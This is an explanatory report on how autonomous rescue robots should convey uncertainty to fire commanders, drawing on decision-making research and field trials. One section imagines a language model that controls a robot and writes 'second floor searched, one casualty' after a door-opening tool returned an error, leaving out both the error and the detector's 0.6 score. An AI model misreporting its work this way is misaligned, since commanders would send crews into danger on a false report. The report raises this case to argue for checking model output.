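# How autonomous robots should report uncertainty to human teams in emergencies

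## What do robots do in fires and rescues, and what do they have to report?

Fire brigades and search teams send rescue robots into places too dangerous or too narrow for people, such as burning warehouses, collapsed buildings and damaged chemical plants. These robots include tracked vehicles, four-legged walkers, drones and thin machines that crawl through rubble. Some carry hoses or tools, but nearly all carry cameras and other sensors, and much of their value lies in the information they send back. *Athena* (2026), a paper on an open design for a tracked rescue robot, dates the first documented use of rescue robots to Chernobyl in 1986, where they surveyed radiation and helped with the clean-up. Responders also used robots at the World Trade Center in 2001 and Fukushima in 2011. *Athena* notes that responders increasingly use robots for work that is very dangerous but not time-critical,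 such as bomb disposal or inspecting buildings that may collapse.

In fires and searches for living people, someone has to act on the robot's findings within minutes or seconds, and those findings may be wrong, incomplete or out of date.

### The machines and who steers them

The heaviest firefighting robots carry hoses. The Los Angeles City Fire Department began using its Thermite RS3 in October 2020 and announced it as the first robotic firefighting vehicle in the United States (LAFD, 2020). The tracked vehicle weighs about 1,600 kilograms and can spray 2,500 gallons of water a minute. In *Fire Departments Adopt Robotic Technologies for Their Operations*, Petrillo counts 39 fires in roughly its first three years, mostly in commercial buildings. A person drives it from up to 900 feet away while watching video and temperature readings from four cameras, including a thermal camera that can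 help find victims. The RS3's operators interpret the information and make the decisions, according to Scientific American's *Firefighting Robots Go Autonomous*. Richard Diede, the captain who supervises the department's heavy equipment, says in Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026) that the robot's greatest value is keeping crews out of places they might not survive.

Petrillo reports that Rosenbauer's smaller RM35 has a control range of 700 feet but a video range of 350 feet. On those figures, a remote operator could keep driving the robot well after losing its video.

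Some vehicles now have software that helps interpret camera images. ASME's *Robotic Firefighting Vehicles* describes the MVF-5, a remote-controlled firefighting vehicle from DOK-ING with a thermal camera on its water cannon and a program that recognises human figures in the image. The vehicle therefore provides the program's findings as well as the images, and a finding can be wrong even when the image is accurate.

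New York's fire department has two four-legged Spot robots, one with cameras and gas sensors and one with an arm. Petrillo calls the model fully autonomous. That is a fair description of how it walks, since it avoids obstacles, climbs stairs and recovers from slips by itself, but people still choose its tasks. When a parking garage in the city collapsed, officers sent in a robot to avoid risking firefighters or dogs. A captain in the robotics unit told Petrillo that robots usually struggle in rubble, and that this mission worked because the robot could keep to ramps and open spaces. At a national rescue-robot competition in Guangzhou in October 2026, robot dogs searched for trapped people through thick smoke. People Daily Online's *Robotics competition drives emergency response innovation in S China's Guangzhou* (2026) reports that human team members directed operations there too, from a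 safe distance.

Drones probably come closest to working alone. With a search tool described in Land Journal, a person assigns an area, software computes a flight path that follows the terrain, and the camera photographs each point six to nine times. After the drone lands, a laptop program searches the images for out-of-place colours, and rescuers search those spots on foot. Software that analysed drone images also found the body of Nicola Ivaldo, a mountaineer missing in the Piedmont Alps, by detecting a red helmet in the snow after months of failed searches, according to OECD's *AI-Assisted Drone Search Locates Missing Mountaineer in Italian Alps* (2026). Firefighting drones, though, are still mainly under human control, according to *FAR*, a proposal by Schrön, Heisel and Pfleging for a robot assistant to fire commanders.

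Some robots have unusual shapes that let them enter tight spaces. Carnegie Mellon University's snake robot has 16 links, each about two inches across, with a camera in its head and a tether to the operator. Carnegie Mellon University's *Snake Robots Support Earthquake Search and Rescue in Venezuela* describes how a team drove it remotely through several collapsed sites after two earthquakes struck northern Venezuela in June 2026, while rescuers and civilians watched the images. In South Korea, a fire in August 2026 left about 210,000 scorched lithium batteries in a military store, and a heavy tracked or legged robot could have set them off. Firefighters stayed outside for nearly two weeks before crews behind blast shields used compressed air to extend an inflatable "vine robot" through the corridors. Jhoo (2026) reports in *Nature-inspired 'vine robot' reaches where firefighters cannot after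 battery facility blaze* that the robot completed a full visual survey without disturbing a battery.

A robot with autonomous functions may also have to work without them. *Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) describes a mission in a burned German chemical plant to open a valve beside a damaged reactor that held explosive gas. The team had a sensor module with laser mapping, thermal cameras and driver-assistance software, but removed it from the robot. The module needed Wi-Fi, which they could not set up over the 200-metre safety distance in the time available, and its housing would not have withstood the corrosive air. The operators therefore steered manually, using three camera images, and took ten minutes over a short approach. A member of the plant's crisis team identified the reactor in those images and helped to pick the right valve. An indoor drone was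 meant to give a second view, but its radio signal could not get through the building.

That matches what responders report. Ruan, Betta and colleagues (2025), in *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness*, surveyed 22 responders in eight countries, and most felt that few robots in the field can operate fully autonomously. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it through their own contacts. In *Optimizing Start Locations in Ergodic Search for Disaster Response* (2025), trained people likewise choose where the robots start and interpret what they collect. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, expect future robots to have variable autonomy. For example, a robot would search a building alone but hand control to a person when the task became more complex or morally difficult.

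A robot in service in 2026 may balance, follow a planned path and label a shape as human without help, but people still mostly decide where to look and what the label means.

### Who hears the report

The operator supervises or steers one or more robots, usually from outside the danger area. The job takes training, which Inna Kovtun, who leads the robotics and drone team of Kyiv's State Emergency Service, received in Austria and Germany. In UNITED24 Media's *5 Robots That Help Save Your Life After a Russian Strike*, she describes the machines as a support tool for skilled people. At a building collapse, a technical search specialist may also use search cameras and listening devices and help judge whether a signal could come from a living person. Robin Murphy, a roboticist who has deployed robots at 29 disasters, has served in that role with a Florida fire department.

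The incident commander decides where crews go and when they withdraw. Commanders usually hear the robot's findings second-hand, while doing other work. Schrön and colleagues describe commanders assessing the scene, coordinating people and managing risk largely by mental and manual effort.

A robot's mistaken report of a victim can send a crew into dense smoke. Kim Yeon-sang, head of South Korea's National Fire Research Institute, says in *Korea looks to AI, drones, robots to make firefighting safer* (Jung, 2026) that about 40 percent of firefighters' deaths during operations come from oxygen depletion, when they become trapped and disoriented in such smoke.

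In an invented example, a robot enters a smoke-filled corridor on the second floor of an apartment building. Its thermal camera picks up a warm shape low against the far wall, and a detection program gives the shape a score of 0.6 for "person". The display draws the same box around anything that scores above 0.5, so the operator can't tell from the box whether the score was 0.6 or 0.95. The operator looks at the picture, can't be certain, and radios "possible casualty, second-floor corridor, far end". Someone at the command post writes "casualty, 2nd floor" on the board, without a time. The commander then sends two firefighters up, and they can't see from the board that the original score was 0.6.

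The uncertainty was lost at the display and again at the board, though no one did anything unusual. It could also have been lost earlier, on the radio link. The link in the German plant carried only basic video and control signals, and a score computed aboard the robot might never reach the operator over such a limited link. The same chain can also leave a person unreported. If the score had been 0.4, the display would have shown no box and the commander would have heard nothing.

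Later judgements then build on the first one. Schrön and colleagues point out that in their proposed assistant, misreading the situation would lead to wrong risk estimates, because each step uses the previous step's output. Kim's institute plans a shorter chain, in which robots and drones collect information, AI analyses it and commanders receive the result. Fewer handovers should mean fewer chances for a word like "possible" to be dropped. But an operator who looks at the picture also checks the software, and a chain that bypasses the operator would lose that check.

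### Four kinds of doubt

The score of 0.6 concerns only whether the shape is a person, and the commander needs to know more before sending anyone up the stairs.

Perception is the most familiar source of doubt. The shape might be a child on the floor or a hot radiator. The robot's confidence is the probability it attaches to one stated finding or prediction. Confidence is useful only if it has good calibration, meaning that it agrees with results, so findings that a robot gives at 80% should prove right about 80% of the time. A false alarm is a report of something that is not there, as when the crew climbs the stairs and finds a radiator. A miss is a failure to report something that is there, like the person whose score came out at 0.4. Lowering the display threshold will catch more people but also cause more false alarms.

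Kim's institute has gathered more than 50,000 data samples of people in rescue scenarios to train its victim detectors, but Lichtenfeld and colleagues warn that existing training sets rarely include burned and deformed objects, so detectors are likely to do worse around them. Responders surveyed by Ruan and colleagues wanted, on average, 74.6% accuracy before they would trust a robot's account of a scene and 67.8% before they would call it useful. One respondent would accept any accuracy, as long as responders knew how reliable it was. That answer may be the most useful, because accuracy is an average over many findings and a commander has to act on one. If a detector is right three times in four overall, one of its findings could still be almost certainly correct and the next no better than a guess.

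The robot also has to report where it searched, because a confidence score on a detected shape gives no information about the areas it did not search. If the smoke hid everything beyond eight metres and the robot passed three closed doors, it could truthfully report "no other casualties seen", but "no other casualties" would be a claim about rooms the camera never entered. Negative findings matter in practice, though they are only as reliable as the search behind them. The Carnegie Mellon team in Venezuela located no survivors, but establishing that nobody was trapped at a site helped the search crews and reassured relatives.

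Information also goes out of date. Four minutes after the sighting, the person may have crawled through a door, and the fire may have reached the stairs. Responders told Ruan and colleagues that their difficulties included slow communications and areas that seemed safe but rapidly turned dangerous. In a flashover, when a room's contents ignite almost together, temperatures can rapidly pass 800 °C, according to Kim. How quickly a finding goes out of date depends on the job. The photographs that showed Ivaldo's helmet would have been nearly as useful a day later, but a report that a corridor is passable might be wrong within five minutes.

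The remaining doubt is whether the robot can do its next task, such as reaching the far wall, pushing the door open and getting back out. This is a prediction about the robot, so a clear view of the corridor does not settle it. Sometimes the limit is a simple number. *500℃ 불길 속으로 성큼 들어가 정찰하는 '로봇견'* (이, 2026), a Korean newspaper report, describes a Chinese robot dog in a protective suit that can work for at most two minutes at 500 °C. More often, someone has to discover the limit. In the German plant, the operators practised on a similar valve in another building and learned that the robot could reach it only at some risk of tipping over, so they had a workshop make an extension for the arm. In a faster emergency, they could not have rehearsed, and the robot would have had to warn them.

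These doubts call for different actions. If the shape is unclear, the robot can look again from another angle. Someone has to search the rooms behind closed doors and revisit the site of an old sighting. If the robot cannot get through the door, another robot or a crew has to go instead. A single overall percentage would hide which of these actions the commander should order. It could also encourage overtrust, which means relying on a machine more than its record justifies. A commander who hears "90% sure" about the shape may assume the figure also applies to the rooms behind the doors.

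### When a language model runs the robot

With the machines described so far, a person turns sensor readings into a report. Researchers are now building robots in which a language model, a program trained to produce text, can do that work and much of the planning. Developers give the model a list of tools, such as "drive to this point", "take a thermal image" or "run the person detector". Given an instruction such as "check the second floor for people", the model writes a plan and then a call to one of the tools. Other software carries out the call and returns the result as text, which the model processes before writing the next call. At the end, the model writes the report.

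*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a doctoral thesis on robots that use such models, names three things that broad ability does not establish: that the robot understood the request, that its actions had the intended effects, and that its internal picture of the world still matches reality. Quartey's approach is to make all three visible. One system turns an instruction into explicit constraints that a person can inspect before the robot moves. Another updates the robot's stored model of the scene after the robot moves something. In a third, the robot learns to predict each movement together with the conditions it should produce, so that software can monitor progress and replan after a failure.

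Even a robot with all of this could send an untrue report. Suppose that in the corridor the call to open the third door returned an error, and the model then wrote "Second floor searched, one casualty at far end of corridor". The detector's 0.6 may have been perfectly calibrated, and the tool returned its error correctly. But the model composes the report as new text, which can leave out both the error and the 0.6 unless developers add a check. Testing the detector would not reveal this fault, so researchers have to compare what the model wrote with what the tools returned and with what was actually behind the door.

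## What form of report can a commander use under stress?

An incident commander may act on a robot's report within a minute, so even an accurate report can be no help if it doesn't suit the way commanders think under that time pressure.

### How fire commanders decide

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, found that fire officers under pressure generally did not compare options. The researchers had expected them to compare just two, rather than list the options, score each one and pick the best, as in the standard textbook account of decision making.

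The researchers interviewed 26 officers, with 23 years' experience on average, about 32 demanding incidents. After each officer told the whole story, the interviewers rebuilt the timeline and identified decision points, meaning moments when the officer could have done something else. At 127 of the 156 decision points, the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what usually works in it. At 18, or just under 12%, the officer compared options, and at the other 11 the officer worked out something new. The officers estimated that 78% of the decisions took less than a minute, and many didn't feel they had made a decision at all.

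In Klein and colleagues' recognition-primed decision model, the commander notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke or the feel of a roof, and matches them to a type of incident learned from past fires. From that match, the commander gets a goal, a typical action and an expectation of what should happen next. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the action, then uses it, adapts it or considers the next action.

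One rescue shows the steps. A woman was hanging from the supports of a road sign on an overpass while two firefighters held on to her. The commander thought of the standard harness, pictured his crew fitting it, and saw that turning her over would endanger all three of them. He rejected a rescue strap for similar reasons. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which can fasten from behind, and ordered one. All this took less than a minute, and he never set two methods side by side. (The belt was too big for her, and she slipped through it into the arms of a crew below.)

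The expectations matter as much as the actions. Another officer sprayed what seemed to be the source of a house fire, but the water had less effect than it should have. The house was also very hot and oddly quiet. He ordered his crew out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the source of the fire was in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water didn't fit together as they usually do.

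This suggests that a robot should help the commander recognise the situation by reporting what it detected, where, and anything that doesn't fit. Klein and colleagues similarly predicted that computer aids would help under time pressure if they described the situation, but that lists of options would go unused or make decisions worse. They did not test this prediction. According to *Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations*, many designers still built support systems that assume an analytical decision-maker.

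The interviews relied on memory, and the researchers had to infer many of the decision points and did not formally check whether different coders would agree. But the officers had described hard incidents, where deliberation should have been most common, and they still denied deliberating when interviewers pressed them about other options.

Recognition also depends on experience. At a burning oil and gas pumping station, local crews who had never seen such a fire argued for days over what to do, and took a week to contain it. Most commanders today have received few reports from robots, so they may have little sense of what a "possible casualty" from a thermal camera usually turns out to be.

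A later British study, *An investigation of operational decision making in situ* (Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey, 2015), avoided relying on memory by using head-mounted cameras to record 23 commanders from six fire services at 33 real incidents. The researchers coded what each commander did as assessing the situation, forming a plan or carrying one out. In 27 of the 33 incidents, the commander's first step after assessing the situation was to act, although national guidance at the time assumed that planning would come first. An average incident contained about 41 instances of assessment and 17 of action, but fewer than six of planning. Commanders also seldom showed signs of anticipating how the incident would develop.

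The pattern was similar at urgent incidents and at calm ones, such as securing a storm-damaged roof, so time pressure alone doesn't explain it. But a camera can't record a plan that a commander makes silently, and the researchers did not judge whether the decisions were good.

Commanders can learn to pause before acting. *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes in Virtual and Simulated Fire and Rescue*, by Cohen-Hatton and Honey, compared standard training with training that included three quick questions: why am I doing this, what do I expect to happen, and are the benefits worth the risks? Commanders who spent about an hour on the training with these questions were more likely to form an explicit plan in virtual reality, in fireground exercises and at a live burn. British guidance now includes similar checks. *Decision-making*, from the National Fire Chiefs Council (NFCC),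 acknowledges that commanders sometimes go directly from situation to action, and advises them to run the checks beforehand if they can, or as soon as possible afterwards.

A robot's report of what it found and where can therefore help the commander recognise the situation. The robot's confidence and reason for doubt can then help the commander quickly check whether the benefits are worth the risks, provided this information arrives in time and the commander can remember it.

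### What stress does to the use of probabilities

To use a probability properly, a commander has to weigh it against what is at stake, and stress seems to make that harder. Klein and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which people trained in analytical methods made better decisions when they had enough time, but there was no evidence that the methods helped under time limits.

In *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures*, Butler, Bowers and colleagues (2021) put 43 British commanders through two simulated emergencies. In one, five children had fallen into a remote sinkhole, and the rules allowed commanders to depart from standard procedure to save life. In the other, a contained fire in a high-rise flat, commanders had no reason to depart from procedure. Eighteen commanders used their discretion only at the flat fire, where the rules didn't allow it, and five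 used it only at the sinkhole. Blood tests and the commanders' own ratings showed that the sinkhole was more stressful.

Butler and colleagues had predicted this from laboratory studies in which stress pushed people towards habit and strengthened their existing biases in gambling tasks. Participants in such studies are typically students stressed by holding a hand in ice-cold water or anticipating a public talk. The two simulated emergencies also differed in much more than stress. A commander may have stuck to procedure at the sinkhole because it seemed unwise to lower a firefighter on equipment that couldn't lift them out again.

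Commanders may also act differently on the same figure. *Situation awareness and habitual or resting bias* (2022) describes fire personnel in simulated incidents who tended to accept either too little information, which led to misses, or too much, which led to false alarms. Pressure may bring out a person's existing habit. If so, one commander could send a crew upstairs on a report of "60%" while another keeps the crew outside.

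NFCC calls uncertainty a primary source of stress for commanders, and lists both too much and too little information as causes. It also links uncertainty to "decision inertia", in which a commander keeps deliberating because every choice might turn out badly. A robot that adds six qualifications to each finding could make this inertia worse.

Numbers are also easy to mishear in noise. "Sixty" sounds much like "sixteen" over a poor radio with a pump running nearby. Pilots and controllers reduce this risk by saying most numbers digit by digit. Short messages are probably better when attention is divided, because a commander listening to two channels may catch only part of each. Of the experiments above, only the gambling tasks used explicit probabilities, so it is still unknown how well a working commander can use "60%" during a fire.

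### The reports crews already use

Many American fire departments already keep radio messages short with the CAN report, which stands for conditions, actions and needs. A crew might radio, "Heavy smoke on the second floor, searching the corridor, need a second hose line." The order is easy to remember, and the commander knows the request comes last. But "conditions" mixes what the crew saw with what it inferred, and the form has no place for how sure the crew is or which rooms it passed without entering.

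British emergency services use METHANE to give one another a first picture of a major incident. The letters stand for whether someone has declared a major incident, the exact location, the type of incident, the hazards, the access routes, the number of casualties, and the emergency services present or required. Crews can convey some doubt about hazards because they list suspected ones as well as confirmed ones. But they report casualties as a number, and "three" could mean three people a paramedic has counted or three warm shapes in a thermal image.

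In a read-back, the person who receives an order repeats it, and the sender corrects anything misheard. This can't show whether the original message was true, but it could keep a statement of confidence from being lost. If an operator radios "possible casualty" and the command post reads back "casualty, second floor", the operator can put "possible" back before anyone writes the report on the board, but only if crews treat the qualifier as part of the message.

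Even a clear report may not persuade a commander. In a factory fire described in Klein and colleagues' interviews, a captain on the roof radioed that the fire was getting out of hand and the roof was becoming dangerous. He was not used to working with this commander, who didn't know that the building had a large rear wing. The captain felt that the commander was discounting his report, so he climbed down and repeated it face to face.

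Like robot operators, search-dog handlers have to vouch for a sense of smell or sight that the commander can't check. Mott and Williams, in *How Can Dog Handlers Help Us Understand the Future of Wilderness Search*, interviewed three handlers in the western United States. One of them told his command post, when it called at about two in the morning, that he was 98% confident his dog was following a missing woman, in the opposite direction to the one witnesses had given. Command didn't believe him and ordered him back, also citing safety. She had gone the way the dog was heading, and she died before anyone found her.

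The handler gave about as strong a number as anyone could, but it didn't convince command. He told Mott and Williams that people at command often don't understand how dogs track, and that there is too little radio time to explain. He also guessed that nobody would have questioned the same claim from a robot "for a second". Such overtrust would be just as bad. In both cases, the commander needs a reason to believe or doubt the figure. Handlers judge their dogs partly by the conditions, since hot, dry air makes a scent harder to follow. Mott and Williams recommend that robots likewise make clear how smoke, dust or temperature affects their sensors.

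### Words, numbers, colours and movement

Words are the easiest way to report confidence over a radio, but people interpret the same words very differently. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior official in the office that wrote it, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, described a later experiment in which 23 NATO officers assigned percentages to sentences that differed only in the expression of probability. They broadly agreed about "better than even" but disagreed widely about most of the others.

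Official definitions of "likely" are of limited help because they differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses the word for a probability of at least 66%, while British intelligence analysts use it for roughly 55% to 75%. The warm shape in the corridor, which scored 0.6, would be a likely casualty on the British scale but not on the climate panel's.

In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested whether adding numbers would help, using sentences from the climate panel's reports. Volunteers who could look up the panel's definitions still read the words as closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they took "very likely" to mean less than the intended 90% or more. Volunteers who saw the numerical range beside the word in the sentence came closer to the intended meaning and differed less from one another. The team found the same advantage in a study across 24 countries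 in 2014. This is a good argument for putting the number in a robot's message rather than relying on a card that defines "possible". But the volunteers were reading quietly, not receiving the sentences by radio relay.

Listeners can also misread a number if they don't know what it measures. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Uncertainty on Display* with 26 people who crossed a virtual street at night in front of a driverless car. In some trials, a screen on the car showed "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of 90% or 20%, and the car braked smoothly. In others, the car had no such screen and signalled uncertainty by slowing, speeding up a little and then stopping. The movement was more abrupt when confidence was low. In every trial, the car also projected a green crossing onto the road and stopped.

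Participants found the percentage easier to notice and more intuitive, and 19 of the 26 preferred it, but four mistook it for the car's battery level. The movement was even more ambiguous. Seven people saw hesitation or uncertainty in it, but others thought the car had a fault, had changed its mind or was confused. The movement was least intuitive when confidence was low, which is when a warning matters most.

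Luo and colleagues measured safety, trust and clarity through questionnaires. Since the car always stopped, the study couldn't show whether the display helped anyone avoid a dangerous crossing. On average, people rated the car as more certain when it displayed 20% and braked smoothly than when it braked unevenly, even when it displayed high confidence. Smooth movement may have reassured them more than the low number worried them. A robot that walks steadily down a corridor while reporting 20% confidence might similarly reassure an operator watching its video.

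Movement is a poor signal for rescue robots because the commander usually can't see the robot, and a pause in rubble could mean doubt, a trapped track or a lost radio link. Colours are quick to read on an operator's screen but don't work very well when spoken. Medical teams already use red for casualties who need immediate treatment, so "red casualty" would suggest urgency rather than doubt. Thermal cameras also often use colour to show temperature. An operator's display could still colour its boxes by confidence, as long as it also prints the number for the operator to read out.

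### What police officers wanted from robot fleets

Searches for missing people leave more time for explanation than fires do, but the people who run them have asked for help with their workload. In *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search*, Zhou, Twardy and colleagues (2026) held focus groups with eight officers from five Virginia agencies. The officers were short of staff. They divided the map into zones, sent people out, and redrew the plan each time a team reported a clue, a sighting or an empty area. Keeping everyone up to date was a heavy burden on commanders, and one lieutenant said that "even small reductions in workload matter".

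The officers thought ground robots could be useful for repetitive coverage, such as patrolling pavements and the edges of water, as long as the robots needed little supervision. They also warned that witnesses often confuse green with blue, or purple with red. A robot searching for "a person in a green coat" should report that the colour came from a witness.

Zhou and colleagues concluded from these discussions that software suggesting a new plan should show what changed, what triggered the change and what uncertainty remains. They also recommend presenting detections as leads for people to check, with an easy way to dismiss them. The officers themselves may not have put it that way. The groups were small, the officers had no robot fleets in service, and the researchers took notes instead of recordings because of confidentiality. Still, the advice fits what the officers described. A commander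 who redraws a search map needs to know which areas have been searched and found empty and which haven't been searched.

### One message, rewritten

Suppose the robot in the apartment building composes its own report, and sends this:

> "The second-floor sweep is largely complete. Thermal imaging shows a heat signature near the far end of the corridor that is consistent with a person, but smoke has reduced image quality and other heat sources can look similar. The person detector returned a score of 0.6. Debris blocked a closer approach. Several rooms are still unchecked because their doors were closed. Further investigation may be advisable."

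Nearly everything in it is true. But it takes about half a minute to say, begins with "largely complete", and leaves the commander to work out what the robot wants. A radio version could be:

> "Possible casualty, second floor, corridor far end. Confidence six in ten. Smoke blurs image. Three rooms unsearched. Need crew to confirm."

That report is 21 words long, and adding "two minutes old" if it has waited in a queue makes it 24. Its last sentence gives the commander a way to settle the question, but leaves open whether the answer is worth the risk to a crew. The robot should report "six in ten" only if testing has shown that its confidence estimates are well calibrated, which a raw detector score of 0.6 doesn't guarantee. If nobody has checked the calibration, the robot should report "confidence unknown".

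Some parts of this message have better evidence than others. Putting the finding and the place first fits the interviews and the camera study, which both found that commanders often act as soon as they recognise a situation, though neither compared different word orders. Pairing "possible" with a number has the strongest experimental support, but the readers in those experiments were under no pressure. The message includes the word "confidence" because of the four people who saw a percentage and thought it referred to a battery. The word also keeps listeners from taking "six in ten" to mean six casualties out of ten. Using "six in ten" instead of "sixty percent" is a judgement about what can be heard over radio noise.

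The evidence for including the reason for doubt is thinner, coming from three dog handlers and the recommendations of the police focus groups. It seems worth including, because a commander who hears "smoke blurs image" can guess that the figure may improve if the smoke clears. The report names the unsearched rooms because of how the police officers update their plans, and it takes "need" from the CAN report, which crews already know. The 25-word limit is a guess at what fits into one short transmission. A fire service could test it in a drill by sending both versions through an operator and a command post and checking what gets written on the board.

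## What have field trials shown about robots reporting to rescue teams?

Nobody seems to have run a drill like that with robots. But since 2001, researchers have studied robots in rubble, tunnels and caves, often alongside professional rescuers, and recorded how people interpreted the information the robots sent back.

### Rubble in New York and Miami

*Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) describes the first known use of robots in urban search and rescue, at the World Trade Center. From 11 to 21 September 2001, while there was still some hope of survivors, rescuers called out the robots on eight shifts but used them on only four. The robot teams searched eight voids, the gaps left inside a collapsed building. Most were less than a metre wide, so the teams mainly used a shoebox-sized tracked robot with a cable for power and video. One person drove it while another handled the cable. The average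 search took 6 minutes and 44 seconds. On one twelve-hour shift, the team spent 13 minutes searching and most of the rest waiting.

These robots had no software for detecting people, so the operator and the rescuers nearby had to interpret the video on the spot. The video was often bad. Most of the voids were full of paper that the robots sank into, so something blocked the camera for an average of 18% of each run. Thermal cameras didn't help, because the hot rubble would have hidden a survivor's body heat. Operators also spent about a tenth of the running time adjusting the headlights. They knew the camera compensated automatically, but said they were trying anything that might give them a better view.

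At one void, the camera showed three sets of human remains at once. Many task force members watched the picture repeatedly but identified only one. Firefighters in Florida noticed the other two when they reviewed the tapes. Murphy concludes that unaided human perception may not be good enough for this work, especially when people are tired. Nobody knows what was in the voids, so we can't tell how often such misses happened.

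The searchers missed what they needed even though the camera had recorded it. If the team had reported "one set of remains, nothing else visible", the reliability of that report would have depended as much on the people watching the screen as on the robot. Keeping the tapes also helped. Murphy recommends that every control unit be able to record and replay video, so that the commander and the crew who dig can watch it themselves.

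Murphy's group had seen hints of the problem in earlier exercises. CRASAR, the centre that coordinated the robot teams in New York, reports in its history *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics* that an operator could drive a robot straight past a victim in front of it.

Jenny Burke and colleagues then studied how robot operators work out what they are looking at, during a 16-hour disaster drill in Miami. They recorded five operators driving robots by remote control, and sorted what the operators and their teammates said by subject and purpose. Their study, published in 2004, found that operators spent significantly more time gathering information about the robot and its surroundings than steering it. The operators had trouble fitting the robot's view into their understanding of the site, and asked colleagues who were there for the missing information.

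According to CRASAR, Burke's doctoral thesis later summed up the lesson as two heads being nine times better than one. The exact ratio is probably unreliable because field drills involve few operators, but it is a good argument for having one person drive the robot while another watches the camera feed. It also means that a radio report of a "possible casualty" is often the result of a conversation, and the commander doesn't see the time that takes.

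### Fire brigades in Europe

NIFTi, a European research project, tested robots with firefighters from Dortmund and from Italy's national fire service. *Experience in System Design for Human-Robot Teaming in Urban Search & Rescue* (Kruijff, Janíček and colleagues) describes a first trial in January 2011, when firefighters steered robots through a mock tunnel accident in a large garage. Three of them tried a 15-minute task with the project's own controls, and two had to stop early. Users understood the scene well, and the maps they sketched placed most objects within a metre of their real positions. But they spent about half their time navigating, and steering took a lot of mental effort, which was one reason the project gave its next robot more autonomy.

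That July, mixed teams of firefighters and scientists explored several sites with a ground robot and a drone, including a multi-storey building that was supposedly on fire. The researchers recorded more than 12 hours of radio traffic. People gave a location for nearly everything they reported, as in "we see a victim under the shelves", followed by the room and the end of the corridor. Kruijff (2012), in *How Could We Model Cohesiveness in Team Social Fabric in Human-Robot Teams*, adds that the mission commander and the ground robot's operator did most of the talking, and that the commander took the lead in all the most effective teams. The robots were still remotely controlled, so people composed all these messages.

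In December 2011, seven people took turns operating the ground robot on missions of about 45 minutes in a real tunnel in Italy, with crashed vehicles, artificial smoke and changing light. By then the robot could navigate by itself and tell the operator aloud what it had observed, whether an action was possible and when it was starting one. But this wasn't enough, and Kruijff reports that when a robot failed to make clear what it was doing, people became less willing to accept its autonomous behaviour.

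Kruijff and colleagues write that an operator needs to know whether the robot is doing anything, what it is doing and why, and whether it has registered its goal as reached. A robot that stands still in smoke for twenty seconds might be computing a route or have a jammed track. If the operator can't tell which, they will probably take over the steering, however capable the robot is, and have less attention left for searching the picture for casualties.

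This finding is a field observation. The researchers didn't run a controlled experiment comparing a robot that explained itself with one that didn't, and they were still analysing their data. They had, however, heard of similar experiences with the robots at Fukushima.

Kruijff's remedy draws on a list of purposes that Burke's group had used to classify people's speech, which included expressing doubt, disorientation or a loss of confidence in some information. Kruijff proposed that robots should be able to communicate for the same purposes, and that they should have defined limits to what they can contribute and a named person to tell when they fail. The paper presents this as future work and includes no working model or test.

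A successor project called TRADR ran from 2013 to 2017 with fire brigades in Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. In September 2016, eight days after an earthquake wrecked the Italian town of Amatrice, the national fire service asked the project for three-dimensional models of two damaged churches that needed shoring up. The team sent in two ground robots and drones, all steered by people using remote control. Three pilots flew drones inside the buildings without a direct view of them, using one another's camera feeds, which gave each pilot something like the second pair of eyes that had helped in Miami. The team also had time to look at the data again, which rescuers searching for living people usually don't have.

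### Forty reports for twenty objects

The Subterranean Challenge came closest to testing when a robot team should report a doubtful finding. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the contest from 2017 to 2021. Teams sent robots into a mine, an unfinished nuclear power station and finally a course inside a cavern in Kentucky. The robots searched for objects such as backpacks, ropes and heated mannequins that stood in for survivors. In the final, only one person per team could communicate with the robots. According to *SubT*, DARPA's page on the contest, a report scored a point if it gave the right type of object and a location within five metres. Each team could submit only a fixed number of reports, to discourage false alarms.

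*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams et al., 2022) lists the limits on how many reports a team could send. In the early rounds, a team had 40 reports for 20 hidden objects, so it could report every object correctly even if half its reports were wrong. In the final, it had 45 reports for 40 objects, so a team that reported every object correctly could send only five wrong reports.

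No team came near that. A team led by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tied for the top score with 23 points (Kottege, Williams and colleagues, 2023, *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy*). It was allowed 45 reports, so it could have made 22 wrong ones and still earned that score. The limit was therefore less strict in practice than it looks, though the teams couldn't know in advance how many objects they would find.

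CSIRO's team nevertheless set a low threshold for its detectors and accepted many false alarms. The course was unlike the places in the training images, so a real backpack in bad light might score no higher than a rock. A threshold high enough to reject the rock would have rejected the backpack too.

If several robots had sent every candidate, they would have swamped the one person who had to review them. For the final, the team added software on board each robot that tracked detections by their position. If a camera detects a backpack in thirty successive frames, all at about the same spot on the map, such a tracker can send one candidate instead of thirty. Kottege and colleagues rebuilt their tracker to compare each new detection with the full history from all the robots, instead of only recent detections from the same robot, so a second robot passing the same backpack later would be less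 likely to report it again.

This cut the number of messages without raising the threshold, so faint objects could still be reported. Rescue robots could use the same method, but they might then report two people lying side by side as one casualty.

The reviewer then worked through a list of findings, checking that each one's picture matched its position on the map before sending the report. A server immediately replied that the report had scored or failed. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) describes the third-placed team's screen, which also showed a confidence figure for each finding and let the supervisor correct the type or position before sending. Reports to the server contained only a type and a location, so they left out the confidence figure.

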